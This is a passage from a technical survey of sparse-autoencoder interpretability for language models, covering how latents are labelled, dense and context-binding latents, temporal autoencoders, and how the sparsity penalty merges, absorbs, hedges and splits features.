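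If a latent is missing from the list, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against this inference because a more specific latent may have absorbed the general one.

### From activating texts to a description

Researchers usually label a latent by collecting training passages on which it is active and asking a language model what the passages have in common, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes. The label can depend on which language model they use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has three descriptions of latent 121 at layer 2 of GPT-2 small. Two name the word "ended", and the third is "phrases related to events reaching a conclusion or ending". For latent 2874 at layer 7, Neuronpedia has one description about sentences in which a period follows a numerical value and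 another about sentence-ending punctuation in general.

New sentences can help distinguish between such descriptions. "The concert finished at ten" fits only the broader description of latent 121, while "She ended up in Leeds" contains the word "ended" but doesn't describe an event ending. If the latent is active on the second sentence and inactive on the first, it responds to the word. A full stop after an ordinary word would test the descriptions of latent 2874 in the same way.

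Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a latent's description roughly as follows. Support is weak if the description rests only on selected passages that activate the latent. It is moderate if the description predicts the latent's activity on unseen passages, both positive and negative. For stronger support, the description must also distinguish the latent from similar ones and pass tests with hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples but lack the described property.

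In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used an automated version of the test. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent from passages on which it was active to varying degrees. The same model then used the description to sort other passages into activating and non-activating ones. For three types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Bhalla and colleagues caution that both steps are noisy and depend on the judge model.

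A description can also score well on a test set and still be far too broad. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, and its description fits 90% of those tokens and 5% of the rest. In a million tokens, the description fits 900 tokens on which the latent is active and 49,950 on which it is inactive, so about 98% of the tokens that match the description don't activate the latent.

A description can accurately fit a latent without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated interpretability scores often fail to separate trained networks from randomly initialised ones. Bricken and colleagues also ask that changing the latent's value affect later layers in a way that fits the description.

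### Current token, context and coming output

Many latents respond to the current token. The "ended" latent appears to do this, and Bhalla and colleagues cite a latent in Gemma 2 2B whose description is about "The" at the start of sentences. Other latents respond to the surrounding text. One of Bhalla and colleagues' own latents, described as "Worship and spiritual practices", was active across a passage from an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita.

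Bricken and colleagues also found narrow latents that depend on both the token and its context, such as latents for prepositions in scientific text. One cannot tell from the passages that activate such a latent whether the model has a feature for the combination or the autoencoder has merged two separate features.

Some latents are easier to describe by the tokens they make more or less likely. To find these tokens, a researcher multiplies the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), and found 114 latents for which at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens began with the same character. Latent 15287, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most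 affected tokens begin with R. Someone who looked only at the tokens it is active on would probably miss this pattern.

Sun and colleagues found that the most frequently active latents in Gemma 2 2B changed in type with depth. In the early layers, these latents mostly depended on the token and its position. Those in the middle layers tracked ideas in the text, and many in the last layers affected the output. The subspaces that these latents span were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, while those in the last few layers differed from both groups. The result covers one model and a small minority of its latents, so rarer latents might change differently.

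### Following one latent through the layers

Separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, so latent 121 at layer 2 of GPT-2 small has no special connection with latent 121 at layer 7. Lawson and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single autoencoder on vectors from every layer, with each vector as a separate example. On any one token, a latent was usually active at a single layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active afterwards, because the residual stream carries information forward.

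They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the latent's value there. For example, if a latent is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another, with equal values, the variance is 0 on each token but 1 over both. In the Pythia models, a latent's variance on single tokens was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over many tokens. The variance over many tokens was 54 to 88% of the total for all latents together, so most latents were not tied to one layer.

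When a latent becomes inactive at the next layer, the model may still represent the feature. The feature's direction could have changed, which Lawson and colleagues call representation drift, or other latents could have grown and pushed this one out of the top 32. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for the drift with a learned linear map at each layer, which brought the vectors closer to their form at the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. A list of latents for "gave" therefore applies to one layer and can be quite different at the next.

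### Latents that are active on many tokens

The list of latents active at one position may include dense latents, which Sun and colleagues define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. An autoencoder trained for sparsity should have few of them, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. It was unclear whether they came from the training procedure or from the activations.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder trained at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. Removing the dense subspace produced an autoencoder with far fewer dense latents than the original, but the control did not. The result held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Separately, they found that longer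 training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

The dense latents seem to depend on something in the activations. If the training procedure always produced a certain number of them, they should have come back in other directions, as the very rare latents did in Nanda's experiment, but they did not. Even so, a dense latent is not necessarily a feature of the model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may together span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions within it, because dense latents occur together so often that many combinations reconstruct the activations equally well.

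Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens are paired with another latent whose encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the opposite direction. When listing the latents active at one position, it makes sense to treat such a pair as one direction with a signed value.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

| Class | What the latents follow | How Sun and colleagues identified them |
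|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the first token |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts activity with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
| Context binding | An idea that differs from text to text | Long runs of active tokens, then a steering test |
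| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than a fifth of the encoder row's length lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Position is useful for almost every prediction, so the model plausibly represents it all the time. For example, predicting a full stop requires some idea of how long the sentence already is. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks into a text, the latents for paragraphs continued to follow the real paragraphs, so a description such as "distance from the last line break" would be wrong.

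Some of the nullspace latents seem to control how certain the model's prediction is. The entropy of the output measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and removing the direction of one of these latents changed it much more than removing randomly chosen directions did. The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

### What "context binding" means

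A context-binding latent is active over long stretches of text, but on different subjects in different documents. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 are an opposite pair. In one document, they appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a register, a slot that holds the current idea. "Binding" here means this temporary link between a direction and a subject, not a link between two features.

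They tested the idea by pushing the activation towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's activating passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same document, and 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. For latents 7541 and 2009, the figures were 4% and 71%.

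This fits a register, but other explanations remain possible. Even if the latent has one abstract meaning in both documents, a continuation about a casino will resemble earlier sentences about the same casino more than sentences about healthcare. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that the latent represents a general property that is hard to interpret. In either case, the standard labelling procedure would do badly because passages from many documents would seem to have nothing in common, so such latents have to be read within a single document first.

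### What separate encoding leaves out

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what an autoencoder assumes when it encodes each position separately. The training loss is a sum over positions, and minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable code under a prior of the form

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) P(z₂) … P(z_T)

Here z_t is the list of latent values at position t. Under this prior, z_t is independent of the latent values at all other positions, and the expected number of active latents is the same at every position.

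Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two language models varied along steadily more dimensions at later positions, as context accumulated. They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations at earlier positions. With 500 earlier tokens, this explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of that would occur by chance, because 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 22% of the variance of a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Most of the 80% must still come from real similarity between positions.

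A latent can still respond to context that attention has copied into the vector, but the loss doesn't favour representing a lasting topic with the same latent at every position. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations near some point vary in m directions and the autoencoder can use at most m active latents, it can keep the error low only by switching to different latents for nearby activations. Two neighbouring tokens could then have quite different lists of active latents even though their vectors are nearly the same.

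### Separating the predictable part from the new part

Lubana and colleagues propose a different autoencoder, which splits each code into two parts:

x̂_t = D(p_t + n_t)

The predictable part, p_t, comes from a learned attention step that takes a weighted average over earlier positions. The novel part, n_t, is the sparse code of what remains, x_t − Dp_t, where D is the dictionary. Only the novel part has to be sparse, so a lot of shared context does not use up the limited number of active latents. The attention weights also depend on the current activation, so p_t is not a forecast made in advance.

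They trained this autoencoder and several standard ones on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, this autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. On stories, it explained 73% and the BatchTopK autoencoder explained 72%. The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 11 to 17% of the variance. A large component that hardly changes from token to token would give this pattern, because it adds length but little variance.

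The two parts also behaved differently on stories. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event. The novel parts and the standard codes showed low similarity overall. When they clustered the standard codes, tokens tended to group by word, so the clusters did not follow the order of the story.

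They then separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and compared each with the codes. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the standard codes scored about 0.36 and 0.54. Some of the predictable part's higher score with the slow half comes from how it is computed, since an average over earlier positions changes slowly whatever the model represents.

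Lubana and colleagues tested grammar with garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where readers first take "man" for a noun and then have to reinterpret it as the verb. Clusters of the standard codes matched the misleading reading, while clusters of the predictable parts matched the correct one. When they compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", only the predictable parts gave consistent similarities between subject, verb and object in both versions. However, later tokens cannot affect the vector at "man", which would be exactly the same in "The old man sat down", so neither part of its code can contain a reading that only "the boat" reveals. The similarity between "the old" and "man" is therefore poor evidence that the model has found the correct reading by then.

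With this method, a researcher needs the activations at earlier positions as well as x_t to compute p_t. The result describes x_t in relation to those earlier activations, so it cannot show what a later layer could extract from x_t alone.

### Training latents to persist

Bhalla and colleagues use neighbouring positions only during training. Their autoencoder reserves 20% of its latents for high-level features, which they expect to last over many tokens, and 80% for low-level ones. The loss has three terms:

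L = L_high + L_all + αL_contrast

The first term is the reconstruction error with only the high-level latents, and the second is the error with all of them. The third is low when the high-level latents at one token are more similar to those at the previous token of the same text than to those from other texts in the batch. Without the comparison to other texts, training could lower this term by giving the high-level latents the same values everywhere. After training, the encoder needs only the vector at the position of interest.

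On Gemma 2 2B, this autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK and 75% for a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same two reconstruction terms but lacks the third term. Bhalla and colleagues also measured how abruptly latents changed between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. The high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding Matryoshka latents, and the low-level latents scored 0.15, compared with 0.12. Across all latents, the scores were 0.13 and 0.14. The third term therefore mostly separated steady latents from changeable ones and had little effect on the average.

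Steadiness alone would be weak evidence of a better dictionary, because the loss directly rewards it. The probe tests are more informative. Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latent values for multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, better from the new autoencoder than from the standard ones. They predicted part of speech about equally well from either kind. The new autoencoder was trained without labels for any of these properties.

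The result depends on which tokens the loss compares. In Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one from the same text, instead of the previous one, raised the score for identifying the question by 0.11, lowered the score for part of speech by 0.10, and left the score for subject almost unchanged. The dictionary therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice of how long a feature should last.

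The same issue arises when Bhalla and colleagues join unrelated texts. Most of their high-level latents change at the boundaries, but a few remain active in the next text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the earlier context and that the latents reflect it. A loss that trains latents to persist could also make them slow to switch off. A probe for the earlier topic, trained directly on the activations, would help distinguish these explanations.

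## How the sparsity penalty merges, absorbs and splits features

Neither term of the training loss measures whether a latent matches a feature of the model, so a dictionary with the wrong directions can have a lower loss than the right one. Small examples with known features show when this happens.

### Merging two features

Suppose a model stores two features along perpendicular unit directions v₁ and v₂, and both are present at strength 1. If each has its own latent, both latents have the value 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent along the unit direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2 could instead reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Merging the features therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ and reduces L0 from 2 to 1.

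If the merged latent takes the place of feature 2's latent in the dictionary, the autoencoder can no longer reconstruct feature 2 properly when it occurs alone. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best value for the merged latent is then 1/√2, which produces (v₁ + v₂)/2. This leaves an error of (v₂ − v₁)/2, with a squared length of 0.5.

So this merger pays only if the features occur together often enough. If P(both) is the share of activations with both features and P(2 alone) is the share with only feature 2, the merged dictionary has the lower loss when

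P(both) × (0.59λ − 0.25λ²) > P(2 alone) × (0.5 − 0.29λ)

The left side is the saving when both features are present. Its λ² term accounts for shrinkage, which lowers the loss a little for each active latent and so benefits two active latents more than one. The right side subtracts 0.29λ from the error because the merged latent has a lower value than a latent for feature 2 would have. The features must occur together about 8 times as often as feature 2 occurs alone when λ = 0.1, but twice as often is enough when λ = 0.4. A linear step followed by a ReLU can compute all the latent values in this example, so the encoder does not prevent the merger.

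A larger dictionary doesn't remove the problem. With three latents, v₁, v₂ and the merged direction can each have one, and merging then adds no reconstruction error. But the third latent could have represented a rarer feature 3, and leaving that feature out raises the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time it occurs. At λ = 0.1, the merged latent still lowers the loss more than a latent for feature 3 would if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as feature 3. The dictionary then has a latent that is easy to describe, such as "red triangle", but none for feature 3, which the model does have. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) credits Till with the point that an autoencoder may increase sparsity by learning a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

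Penalising dictionary directions that are close together might reduce merging, since the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its parts. However, a model that uses superposition also stores some features in directions that are not orthogonal, and the extra penalty would push their latents away from the correct directions.

### Absorption

Merging needs no spare latent when one of the features never occurs alone. For example, a feature for the word "short" always occurs together with a feature for words that start with S. Call the general feature the parent, with direction p, and the specific one the child, with direction c. The activation is p for other words that start with S and p + c for "short". Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

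| Activation | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 active, penalty λ | 1 active, penalty λ |
| p + c | 2 active, penalty 2λ | 1 active, penalty 1.41λ |

The dictionary with the combined direction has the lower L1 and the lower L0, and no dictionary can have a lower L1 loss on these data. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so any exact code for p + c has an L1 norm of at least √2, and the code that uses the combined latent has exactly that norm. The same dictionary is still best when some reconstruction error is allowed.

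In this dictionary, the parent latent does not activate on "short" even though the parent feature is present, which is called absorption. Reading the passages that activate the parent latent would not reveal this exception, because "short" is not among them. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a latent for female names does not activate on "Lily" because another latent specialises in that name.

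*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuous path to this solution along which the loss always falls. The parent's encoder row is p − δc, the child's direction is c + δp, and δ increases from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays exact, while the sum of the latent values for p + c falls from 2 to 1. The proof does not fix the lengths of the directions. If the penalty multiplies each latent value by the length of its direction, the sum becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

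They then trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two. The latents for the other two features were still correct.

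Absorption can also be partial. An absorbing latent adds the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent makes up the difference when their relative strengths change. In a version of the experiment where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent was 1 when the parent occurred alone at strength 1. With the child also present, it fell to 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1 and to 0 when it was 0.75. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another version, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

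A BatchTopK autoencoder also absorbed features, although it has no L1 penalty. When it represents two features with one latent, it can activate another latent within its fixed budget, which lowers the reconstruction error.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letter of a word, after a few examples of words with their first letters. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for this model. They usually found one or two latents that clearly aligned with a letter's probe, but no autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

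Latent 6510 at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On "short", it was inactive, and latent 1085, which responds to forms of that word, was active instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

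An intervention supported this reading. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 relative to the average incorrect letter's, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the part of the "short" latent that pointed along the general feature.

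Shi and colleagues report that average absorption rates across the Gemma Scope dictionaries reached about 0.35. At that rate, absorption affects about a third of the words that the probes classify correctly. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK autoencoders on the Llama model.

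### Detecting absorption with a probe

A researcher who can label a property can measure its absorption in four steps:

1. Train a probe for the property on the activations, and keep the held-out examples that the probe correctly recognises as positive.
2. Find the main latents for the property by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on, for as long as each extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
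3. Select the examples on which all the main latents are silent.
4. On each of these, estimate how much every latent affects the model's answer. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is larger than the next one by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of examples kept in step 1. Step 2 prevents ordinary splitting from counting as absorption. In an example of ordinary splitting, one dictionary at layer 0 had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, and using both clearly raised the F1 score. This kind of split does little harm because a researcher can recognise both latents and add them up.

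Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent is still weakly active. But Shi and colleagues point out that the thresholds were set by hand and that the false-positive rate is unknown. The measure also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the vector at the word's position has little effect.

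An alternative works at any layer. If w is the probe's direction, the share of its reading that comes from latent i is

fᵢ⟨dᵢ, w⟩ / ⟨x, w⟩

If the main latents are inactive and another latent has a high share, this suggests absorption. One can also add the shares of several latents, or include partial absorption by allowing the main latents a small share. This version does not need a prompt that makes the model use the property, so it gives no evidence that the model uses it.

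If no labels are available, the weights can suggest which pairs of features to test for absorption. Absorption gives the parent's encoder row a negative component along the child's direction, while the parent's dictionary direction stays correct. Interference also makes encoder rows differ from dictionary directions, so this pattern alone does not prove absorption.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

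Absorption grows with dictionary size, but Chanin and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries have a different problem, which they call hedging. In hedging, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

In the simplest experiment, an autoencoder had one latent for two perpendicular features, a parent and a child that occurred only with the parent. The parent was present in 25% of activations, and the child in a fifth of those. A latent that points along the parent misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent towards the child, in a ratio of about 0.24 to 1, reduces the error to about 0.038. The trained latent did tilt this way, with about a quarter as much child as parent. A higher L1 penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the child occurs only when the latent is already active.

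Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When the second feature could occur alone but was more likely when the first was present, the single latent mixed the two at a low penalty and recovered the first at a higher one. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature, whatever the penalty. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both correlated features. This agrees with the merging condition, because the features occurred together only two-thirds as often as the second occurred alone.

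Absorption and hedging differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error with too few latents |
| Relation between the features | Usually parent and child | Any correlation |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Where it appears in the mistaken latent | Encoder row | Encoder row and dictionary direction |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy as a control. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They measured how much the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero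 at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Since "rel" has other uses, this is consistent with the old latent being a general one that had carried part of a more specific feature.

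### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries at once. Its loss is the sum over a few sizes m of

‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and S_m is the sum of their values. Suppose the parent latent is among the first m and the child latent comes later. If the parent latent is inactive on p + c, the first m latents reconstruct nothing, and their squared error is 2 instead of 1. When λ is small, this raises the loss by more than absorption lowers it in the full dictionary.

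*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial features with known parents and children. A standard autoencoder absorbed the parent features, but the Matryoshka version did not. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders trained on language models also do better on the absorption measure of SAEBench, a public benchmark. An audit of SAEBench advised against using two of its other measures but did not check the absorption measure.

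But the inner dictionaries are small, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight of the inner losses to try to make the two errors cancel. With one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained autoencoders with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and on predicting properties from a few latents, and still had good absorption scores. But a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every feature, and Chanin and colleagues expect both errors to remain.

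As Shi and colleagues note, the nesting also imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding "fruit" in the inner dictionary and "apple" in the outer one isn't evidence that the model organises them this way.

Two proposals change other parts of the training. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption and splitting arise because the sparsity objective treats each activation separately, so the same feature can have different latents on different activations. It adds a term that compares activations across a batch to make the choice of latents more consistent. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text and reports less absorption for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The merging condition suggests why this could work, since the disruption makes the features occur together less often.

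### Splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents can take the place of a general one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose in a dictionary of 512 latents, but in a dictionary of 16,384 they found one for "the" in mathematics with an emphasis on complex analysis and another with an emphasis on topology and abstract algebra. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more troublesome case, in which commas, full stops and question marks each have a latent but punctuation in general has none, even though the model may use the general category.

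Narrow latents can correspond to narrow features of the model, but the L1 loss can also produce them when no such features exist. The L1 penalty for reconstructing an activation is lowest when one latent points exactly along it. If "the", "mathematics" and "topology" are perpendicular features of strength 1, reconstructing their sum with three separate latents gives a penalty of 3λ, while using one latent for the combination gives 1.73λ. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations.

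Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was known. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. More data would not have helped, because the comparison did not depend on a limited sample. The same researchers found a possible case of this problem in GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents shared a simple yes-or-no property about the order of names in a sentence. Most of these latents were active on different small sets of prompts with no clear theme.

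A strong penalty can have the opposite effect and replace several children with one shared latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a penalty on L0. Suppose k children are active, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Separate latents cost kλ. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves out the k individual parts, for an error of kα². The single latent is cheaper when

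λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. In tests on artificial data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, but here the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear.

### What each encoder assumes about geometry

The encoder limits which sets of activations a latent can pick out, regardless of the penalty. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, where w·x + b is above a threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) points out that such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent picks out concepts by their angle, because it is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. The value of k stays the same however many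 dimensions a concept needs.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on clusters of points, with each cluster representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but never above about 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

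The same paper introduces SpaDE, an autoencoder whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster in two dimensions, but it sometimes divided one cluster into several parts. It too makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and all the experiments used concepts that exclude each other. In a language model, one activation is usually a sum of several active features, so the exact scores may not carry over.

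### Curved and continuous features

Some features vary continuously instead of being present or absent. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Latent values cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions in that plane to reach every point. With three directions 120 degrees apart, a point on the circle halfway between two of them needs both latents at the value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The penalty at such a point falls to 1.41λ with four evenly spaced directions and 1.04λ with twelve. If only one latent can be active, adding directions reduces the largest squared error, from 0.5 with four to 0.067 with twelve and 0.017 with 24.

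An autoencoder can lower its loss by covering one circle with many latents, each active around a certain time. A researcher might label one of them "about three o'clock" and mistake it for a separate feature, although the model has a single two-dimensional feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds, meaning curved shapes with few dimensions, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied one concept at a time in a fixed sentence and found that the activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model seems to respond to positions between the named values. Bhalla and colleagues admit that calling these shapes manifolds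 is partly a hope, because nobody has established that the activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

They distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. It can use a small fixed group of latents whose directions span the whole shape, so that their values change as the activation moves along it. Or it can tile the shape with latents that each respond to one region. They prove that an idealised sparse decoder finds the small group if k latents span the manifold's k dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two dictionary directions have an inner product of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For the twelve latents on the circle, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.87, well above the limit of 1/3 for a plane.

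Bhalla and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial sums of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. Small groups of latents represented the manifolds best when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated latents each covered a fragment of a manifold. When many more were active, redundant latents were active at every point and no longer indicated a particular region, which they call dilution. Shi and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, all five types of autoencoder they tested continued to improve with many more latents than a manifold has dimensions.

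Researchers may still be able to reassemble a manifold afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents using a statistical model of which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. Comparing the latents' directions alone isn't always enough, because latents for different parts of one manifold can point in quite different directions. In language models, many latents respond to parts of several manifolds, so they consider the method unreliable there, though they know of no better one.

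### Telling a merged latent from a conjunction

A latent for red triangles could merge the model's separate features for red and triangle, or it could match a conjunction that the model itself has formed, for example to record which colour belongs to which shape. Testing the latent on red squares and blue triangles may not show which is true, because a merged latent can be inactive on both if the encoder has learned to activate it only when the two features occur together.

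The activations themselves are more informative. A researcher can collect texts about red triangles, red squares, blue triangles and blue squares, with everything else as similar as possible, and compute from the average activations

red triangle − red square − blue triangle + blue square

If the model only adds colour and shape features, every term cancels and the result is zero. If it also has directions for particular combinations, those directions generally remain. In practice the result is never exactly zero, so the baseline for comparison is the result after shuffling the labels. The test does not use a dictionary, so the sparsity penalty cannot affect it.

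The latent's direction can also help distinguish a pure merger from a latent that includes a separate direction for the conjunction. One can estimate the directions for "red" and "triangle" with probes and measure how much of the latent's direction lies outside the plane they span. For a pure merger, none of it does. If the model adds a third perpendicular direction of the same strength for the conjunction, and one latent represents the whole sum, the part outside the plane is 1/√3, or about 0.58, of the latent's length. Hedging can also add a component outside the plane, so the researcher should check that this component appears specifically with red triangles.

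Leask and colleagues took a related approach without probes. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder, according to Shi and colleagues. The second autoencoder used about four active latents for each direction and explained 55% of the directions' variance. In similar work cited by Chanin and colleagues, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These results suggest that many latents are combinations, but they come only from the dictionary's weights, so the model could still treat some of these combinations as single units.

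Retraining can also help distinguish a merged latent from a latent for a real conjunction. A merged latent reduces the sparsity penalty less as λ falls, or as the two features occur apart more often in the training text, so separate latents or a latent for a rarer feature should eventually replace it. A latent for a real conjunction is more likely to remain, because the autoencoder cannot reconstruct the extra direction without it. Finding the latent again in a larger dictionary is weaker evidence of a real conjunction, since a larger dictionary has more room for merged latents.

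A merged latent can be correct because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the model itself may merge two features that usually occur together. A dictionary that also merges them differs from the researcher's list of features but describes the model accurately. If the model does merge the two features, probes for them should have nearly the same direction, and the model should perform poorly on texts that contain only one of them.

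## Ways a single vector can record which features belong together

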